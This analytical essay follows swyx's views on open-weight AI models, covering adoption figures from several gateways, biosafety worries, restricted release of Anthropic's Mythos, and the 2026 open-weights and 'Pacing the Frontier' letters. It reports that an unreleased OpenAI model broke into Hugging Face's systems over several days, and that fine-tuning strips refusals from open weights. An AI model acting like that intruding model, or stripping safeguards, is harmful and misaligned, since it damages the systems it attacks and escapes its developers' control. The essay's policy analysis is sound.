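Swyx was right about the direction of the overall share. Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter from May to September 2025, soon after he had repeated the 5 per cent figure. Open models handled about a fifth of the tokens but brought in about 4 per cent of the revenue, because they cost about a sixth as much per token. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) gives OpenRouter's figures for a week in April 2026, the month of his reversal, by which time both shares had more than doubled. Vercel's monthly figures cover the period since then. The July figures are from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and the August figures are from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

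| Gateway and period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May–September 2025 | 20.7% | 4.2% |
| OpenRouter, week of 13 April 2026 | 48.4% | 15.3% |
| Vercel, April 2026 | 11% | under 4% |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% |

For April 2026 the figures from the two gateways are 48 and 11 per cent, so neither can stand for the whole market. They differ partly because Vercel's shares include only four Chinese developers that serve their own models, and leave out Alibaba's Qwen and any model that customers reach through another provider. OpenRouter also attracts people who like to switch between models, and Nagle and Yue think this makes open models look more popular there than they are elsewhere. They estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1 per cent of the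 market.

OpenRouter's users have also changed over time. In the first week of 2024 closed models had 15.6 per cent of its tokens, so open models had a far larger share then than in 2025, when Nagle and Yue measured it. Data over a longer period would therefore show the open share falling sharply and then partly recovering. Neither change necessarily means that any particular company changed its mind, because new customers can also shift the share.

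Vercel's surge depended heavily on one model developer, DeepSeek. Its share of the gateway's tokens rose from under 1 per cent in April to a quarter in July, mostly because it took over work in personal-assistant apps that had gone to Google. DeepSeek's cheapest model, V4 Flash, handled nearly a fifth of all the gateway's tokens. That is a real gain for open models, but it looks more like builders buying the cheapest adequate model than agent labs training their own.

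Measuring by spending, as swyx asked, makes the rise look smaller but doesn't reverse it. Until June, open models on Vercel gained volume but not spending. Spending on them rose in July because of Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, which earned more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek. Anthropic still received 65 per cent of all spending that month on 30 per cent of the tokens, and more than 80 per cent of spending on coding agents, Cognition's field. These are estimates, because Vercel values every request at the list price, ignoring the discounts swyx was worried about.

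A low price alone has never been enough to win builders over. Nagle and Yue found many users paying for a closed model when a cheaper open one had better benchmark scores. They estimated that switching would save customers across the market $24.8 billion a year, assuming that only price and scores matter. In Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle accepts that companies have good reasons to hesitate, including the cost of rebuilding what they have made around a closed model and concerns about reliability, which Goyal also raised in 2024. *State of AI* (2026) compares models on OpenRouter and finds that those priced 10 per cent lower get only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. Cheap models are often weaker, though, so this comparison can't show what would happen if a given model's price fell.

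Use of closed models also grew, though more slowly than use of open ones. Weekly use of the leading American labs' closed models on OpenRouter rose from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens after DeepSeek released R1, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

Ramp's data cover only its own customers, but they record what American businesses pay, so they avoid the gateways' bias towards people who like switching. The price per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents, and frontier models' share of usage dropped from 53 per cent in early August to 45 per cent by September. The top 1 per cent of spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 per cent in August. This fits swyx's claim that the biggest users now care about cost. It doesn't necessarily mean they are choosing open models, as he also claims, because a company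 can save money with a small closed model too. On Vercel in July, for example, 85 per cent of OpenAI's added volume went to GPT-5-Nano, its cheapest GPT-5 model.

These figures hardly cover the companies swyx cares about most. Nagle and Yue excluded fine-tuned models and couldn't see models that people run on their own machines. An agent lab that trains on Kimi's weights and serves the result through Fireworks, as Cursor did, doesn't need OpenRouter. The best evidence for such companies comes from the providers, which have a commercial interest in the figures. According to Constellation Research, Fireworks says that it serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day and that over 95 per cent of its traffic comes from models specialised on customers' own data. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, attributes the same 40 trillion to customised models alone and expects the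 company's total to be well above 100 trillion, which would put the customised models' share below 40 per cent. The two accounts are ten weeks apart and hard to reconcile. Lambert, who collects such data, calls all measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". Both accounts still support swyx on the point that, by late 2026, companies were running models customised from open weights on a very large scale. Hardly any of Goyal's customers had been doing so two years earlier.

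## His remarks on misuse, safety and restricted release

Swyx has said far more about the price and quality of open models than about their dangers. He addressed the dangers most directly when a guest asked about them in the last minutes of the live discussion of Llama 2 in July 2023.

### The doom question

The guest, Anton Troynikov of the database company Chroma, asked whether Llama 2's release had made AI doom more or less likely. Simon Willison said he didn't care about doom scenarios. He put the chance at perhaps 5 per cent and said Llama 2 hadn't changed it. Another speaker, unnamed in Latent Space's transcript, thought a model people could take apart would help them prepare for trouble. Troynikov agreed, because researchers could then study the insides of real models instead of reasoning about hypothetical ones.

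Swyx called himself "a pretty high P doom person". P(doom) is an informal estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity. He gave no number, and in this field "pretty high" could mean 10 per cent or 60 per cent. But he said his estimate had "moved down", because a later model such as Llama 3 could explain the weights of Llama 2. He thought this would help "quite a bit" with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

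Troynikov, who was sceptical of such "just ask the model" approaches, asked how anyone would know that the explaining model's explanations were true. Swyx suggested swapping one of the positions on a Go board and seeing what happened. He said people had already done very small versions of this, then conceded that his answer was "hand wavy". Troynikov left the subject for another day.

Swyx was probably thinking of an experiment with a different board game, Othello. Researchers had trained a small model on lists of moves and found a pattern inside it that seemed to represent the board. They then altered the pattern as if one piece had changed colour, and the model began predicting moves that were legal on the altered board. This is a reasonable reply to Troynikov, since researchers can test an explanation without relying on anyone's honesty, by changing a particular part of the model and checking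 whether the result matches what the explanation predicts. But the researchers knew what the right result would be because Othello has rules, and there are no comparable rules for judging whether a model would deceive its users.

Later work has partly answered Troynikov's question. In December 2025 Adam Karvonen and colleagues described language models trained to take in another model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and answer questions about them in plain English. These "activation oracles" could recover facts and harmful tendencies that researchers had trained into a model, even when the text it was processing didn't mention them. The researchers could check the answers because they knew what they had trained into the model. Troynikov's question still has no good answer for tendencies that nobody put there deliberately.

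Swyx's argument also has a gap that Troynikov didn't mention. Meta could have used Llama 3 to explain Llama 2 without publishing either, so open weights improve safety in this way only if outsiders find things that the developer would have missed or kept quiet about. That is plausible, but swyx didn't argue it. His argument also deals only with a model that is dangerous in itself. Understanding a model's weights does little to stop a person from using it to do harm.

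### Biosafety and Mythos

In April 2026, Swyx was worried about people misusing AI. In the interview with Jacob Effron, he described a dinner with Mike Krieger of Anthropic at which the guests took turns naming their greatest worry. Swyx named biosafety, though he admitted to Effron that it was a cliché. According to Latent Space's transcript, the others asked whether he really meant that someone at home could make a virus that killed half of humanity, and he told them to read the risk reports. Krieger thought security was the bigger issue. Swyx realised afterwards that Krieger had been "sitting on Mythos", the model Anthropic later gave only to selected companies.

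Swyx was unimpressed by this restriction. He said Mythos was a very good model but Anthropic should tone down its marketing. He also said it was "not really a private model" if 40 companies had it, and that if each had 10,000 employees, there would be bad actors among them. His figures give a rough upper limit of 400,000 users, because a company need not let every employee use Mythos. Effron replied that he hoped this was still not as bad as releasing it widely.

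Effron's reply is right but incomplete. If one person in a million would use such a model to do serious harm, we would expect 0.4 such people among 400,000 employees and 1,000 among a billion users. The kind of access also matters. An employee who uses Mythos through Anthropic's service leaves a record there, and Anthropic can refuse a request or close the account. Someone with a copy of the weights can work unobserved for as long as they like. Swyx's criticism therefore shows that restricting access is an imperfect safeguard. Someone who accepts it could just as well conclude that Anthropic should have given Mythos to four companies instead of 40.

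Swyx didn't conclude that Anthropic should publish the weights. He contrasted its policy with OpenAI's, which he described as inclined to enable access everywhere and see what happened, but he meant access to a service, not to weights. When Effron remarked that a cynic would attribute the difference to how much computing power each company had, swyx agreed that there was some truth in this. He expected the rationing to be temporary and thought that within about two years companies would have enough capacity to offer everyone models with more than 10 trillion parameters.

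In his next remark he went further in accepting that developers hold models back. Google had announced its first Gemini models in three sizes, and swyx's theory was that it kept the largest "in a basement" and distilled smaller ones from it, though he said nobody at Google had confirmed this. He thought this was "as it should be" for any lab, because few customers would pay to run the largest model. Still, someone who believed that developers owe the public their best weights would be unlikely to say this.

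### The letter for open weights

By July 2026 Washington was debating whether to restrict open-weight models, especially Chinese ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that the two companies shared a position at odds with that of researchers, start-ups and other advocates of open models. Critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors.

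Two days later a group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defend distillation as a normal technique and ask policymakers to use narrower legal means against unlawful copying of closed models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found the passage on distillation surprising. He read the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban on safety grounds, and he thought it was reasonable to fear one after what had happened to Anthropic's Fable 5.

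Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), although both sell mostly closed models. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. They included Cognition, where swyx works, and Fireworks, which he has advised, but not Latent Space. An employer's signature is weak evidence of what an employee thinks, and Cognition has commercial reasons to want a good supply of open models.

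The newsletter commented irritably on 27 July that the debate produced "a lot of grandstanding" while everyone waited for the few players who would decide the outcome. It pointed out that the companies joining the signatories "obviously benefit from more open models", and called their stance populist. It found OpenAI's hesitation and Anthropic's refusal "all very predictable, and all somewhat exhausting". It advised anyone who didn't make law, chips or models to skip the argument and read the technical report on Kimi K3, which Moonshot had just released.

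In that comment, Latent Space takes no side on whether governments should restrict open weights. If anything, it is harder on the letter's supporters than on Anthropic, and it treats the actual release of an open model as the only news worth having. The comment is unsigned, so it counts as the newsletter's view. Its advice that builders ignore the dispute is less neutral than it sounds, because a ban on Chinese weights would have taken K3 away from many of the readers it was telling to study the model.

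### Whether openness makes models safer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter for the company in a statement on the same day as the newsletter. He wrote that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He asked for tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

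His case for caution is that developers have less control over misuse once they release a model's weights. If customers get a closed model to help with a cyberattack, the company can add a filter the same day, ban the accounts or withdraw the model. A developer that has published weights can do none of this to the copies. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests before release, but users can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI risk, has long argued that open weights are unsafe for this reason and that nothing can fix it. The companies concede part of the point in their letter, accepting that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

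The Llama 2 discussion had included harmless examples of why people want to remove refusals. Fanelli had seen a tweet from someone who asked the model how to kill a process (stop a program) and was told that one can't kill things. Willison had asked for all the animal emoji, and the model had called the request disrespectful. With the weights, a builder can train out these refusals, but the same procedure also works on a refusal to help with a pathogen. A developer's last chance to test an open model properly is before release. Fanelli noted that Meta had held back a 34-billion-parameter version, which looked about twice as unsafe on its chart, because it had not had time for proper testing.

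Hardware is expensive enough that most K3 users will rent the model from an inference provider, which can watch for abuse much as Anthropic does. This gives some protection, but a well-funded group can rent machines and run the model itself, and the protection weakens as smaller models improve.

The case for open release begins with research. Luca Soldaini is a scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the weights, data and code of the models it builds. In a talk at a Latent Space event, which Latent Space published as *2024 in Open Models* (2024), he said that large areas of work on how models behave, including interpretability, "could not happen at all" without open models. Nathan Lambert had made a related point in the Llama 2 discussion. He said that academic research on language had become concentrated on OpenAI's paid service, and that OpenAI could delete a researcher's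 fine-tuned models at any time. Experiments on a deleted model can't be repeated. Lambert's publication, Interconnects AI, signed the July letter.

These are better reasons than the one swyx gave in 2023, because they explain what outsiders add. They apply most clearly to models that are useful to study but not very dangerous. A researcher who wants to know how a model represents a lie can learn a great deal from one with 8 billion parameters, and may not need the most capable model. But some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the largest models, and outsiders would need access to those to study it.

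The letter also argues that openness helps defenders. Its supporters gained an example that same month, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems and took some 17,600 actions there over several days. Hugging Face's staff could not reconstruct so many steps by hand, so they used AI. According to the recap in Latent Space, closed models could not reliably tell an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

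The model that did the damage had not been released to anyone, which counts against the idea that keeping a model closed keeps it harmless. The incident also shows that defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse them. OpenAI or Anthropic could give approved security teams a less restricted service, but a victim would then have to get approval during an attack, perhaps from the company whose model was attacking it.

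Amodei doubts that wider access generally favours defenders, and his main example is biology. A company can sometimes fix a flaw in its software within hours and send the fix to every customer. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with materials that are easy to buy, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute even when everything goes well. His argument doesn't depend on his motives, though he sells closed models and would gain from rules that slow down open competitors. The letter doesn't answer his argument, because its examples of defence come from cybersecurity.

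This matters more for swyx than for most commentators because at the dinner he chose biosafety over security, and the case for open release is weakest in biosafety. He has not said publicly how he reconciles that worry with his enthusiasm for ever more capable open models. He could argue that today's open models are not yet good enough at biology to be dangerous, or that testing before release would catch those that are. Amodei's proposal for testing, which the newsletter's comment didn't discuss, would fit either view.

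### Pacing the frontier

On 28 July, the day after the newsletter told most readers to ignore the dispute, employees of the leading AI companies published a different statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. It says the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It also says that competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone. The signers therefore asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

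In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), Mowshowitz stressed that the letter is a request to prepare for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. Someone who thinks a slowdown now would be a mistake can sign it. He would have liked plainer language about the danger of extinction, but thought that fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded letter.

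The signers included Amodei, Krieger, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 entries from the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic's staff account for 533 entries and OpenAI's for 330. Nolan (2026) reported the next day, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the total had passed 1,200. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Swyx is not among the named signers, but that means little because the statement was for employees of frontier AI companies.

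The newsletter took the new statement seriously, quoting it in full as something "we CANNOT ignore". It opened by recalling the 2023 letter in which Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others asked for a six-month pause in AI, which most of the industry's leaders ignored. "Today, the pausers have the last laugh," it said. It also observed that the statement was more official than its signers' "personal capacity" suggested, because Amodei had signed it and OpenAI's own account was promoting it.

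This opening is unsigned too, but its writer mentions having "dedicated an entire day of Autoresearch keynotes" to AI that improves itself. Swyx runs the AI Engineer conferences, so he almost certainly wrote it. The writer also refers to the previous day's advice as something "we said", so swyx may well have written that comment too.

At the same conference he had handed out stickers that read "RSI until AGI". RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. The slogan celebrated the process that the signers feared. The stickers may have been a joke, and he could have found the subject both exciting and frightening. But his behaviour in the summer of 2026 doesn't suggest that a high P(doom) had made him want AI research to slow down.

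Wang also doesn't say in the opening whether the government should do what the signers asked. He then turns to the attack on Hugging Face and ends with "What coincidental timing, this attack and this letter". He may have meant that the attack proved the signers right, or that the companies were making use of it.

He doesn't connect the statement to open weights either, although the two subjects are related. If a government wanted companies to slow down, it would have to know who was training powerful models. Every published model gives more organisations a starting point for training, and nobody can withdraw it when a slowdown begins. The two July letters, both supported by OpenAI, are still compatible, because the first opposes premature restrictions and the second asks for tools that governments might never use.

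### Laws on open release

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that had divided American AI developers all year. In his veto message, which Mowshowitz reproduced with comments, Newsom said the bill would have required developers of large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and set up a state Board of Frontier Models. Mowshowitz replied that it mostly required developers to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. Many supporters of open models opposed the bill because they feared that developers would be held responsible for what others did with their weights.

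Swyx appears to have made no public statement for or against SB 1047, or on whether the law should limit open release at all. He talks for hours on recordings every month, so it would be easy to miss a passing remark, though not a sustained campaign. Lambert and Mowshowitz, by contrast, both wrote about the bill at length while it was under consideration.

Latent Space leaned slightly against regulation that year. Its introduction to Soldaini's talk lists the regulatory debates in Europe, California and the White House among the challenges facing research on open models. Soldaini complained of "strong lobbying efforts" to portray AI as a new and extremely risky technology, though he agreed that people should always consider a technology's risks. But Soldaini was a guest, the introduction is unsigned, and a publication can describe a law as a challenge without opposing it.

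The question has since come up again in Congress, where the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report calling American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The report warned that removing the models later would take years. It recommended keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them. The companies it cited included DoorDash, which had signed the July letter, and Cursor, one of swyx's two examples of an agent lab that trains its own models.

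Amodei fears what an attacker could do with published weights, whatever country they come from, while the chairs are concerned about American companies depending on a Chinese supplier. Open weights reduce that dependence in one respect, because Moonshot can't switch off a copy that runs in Virginia. But a company that has built its product on K3 would still rely on Moonshot for the next version, and it can't easily check what Moonshot trained into this one without knowing the training data.
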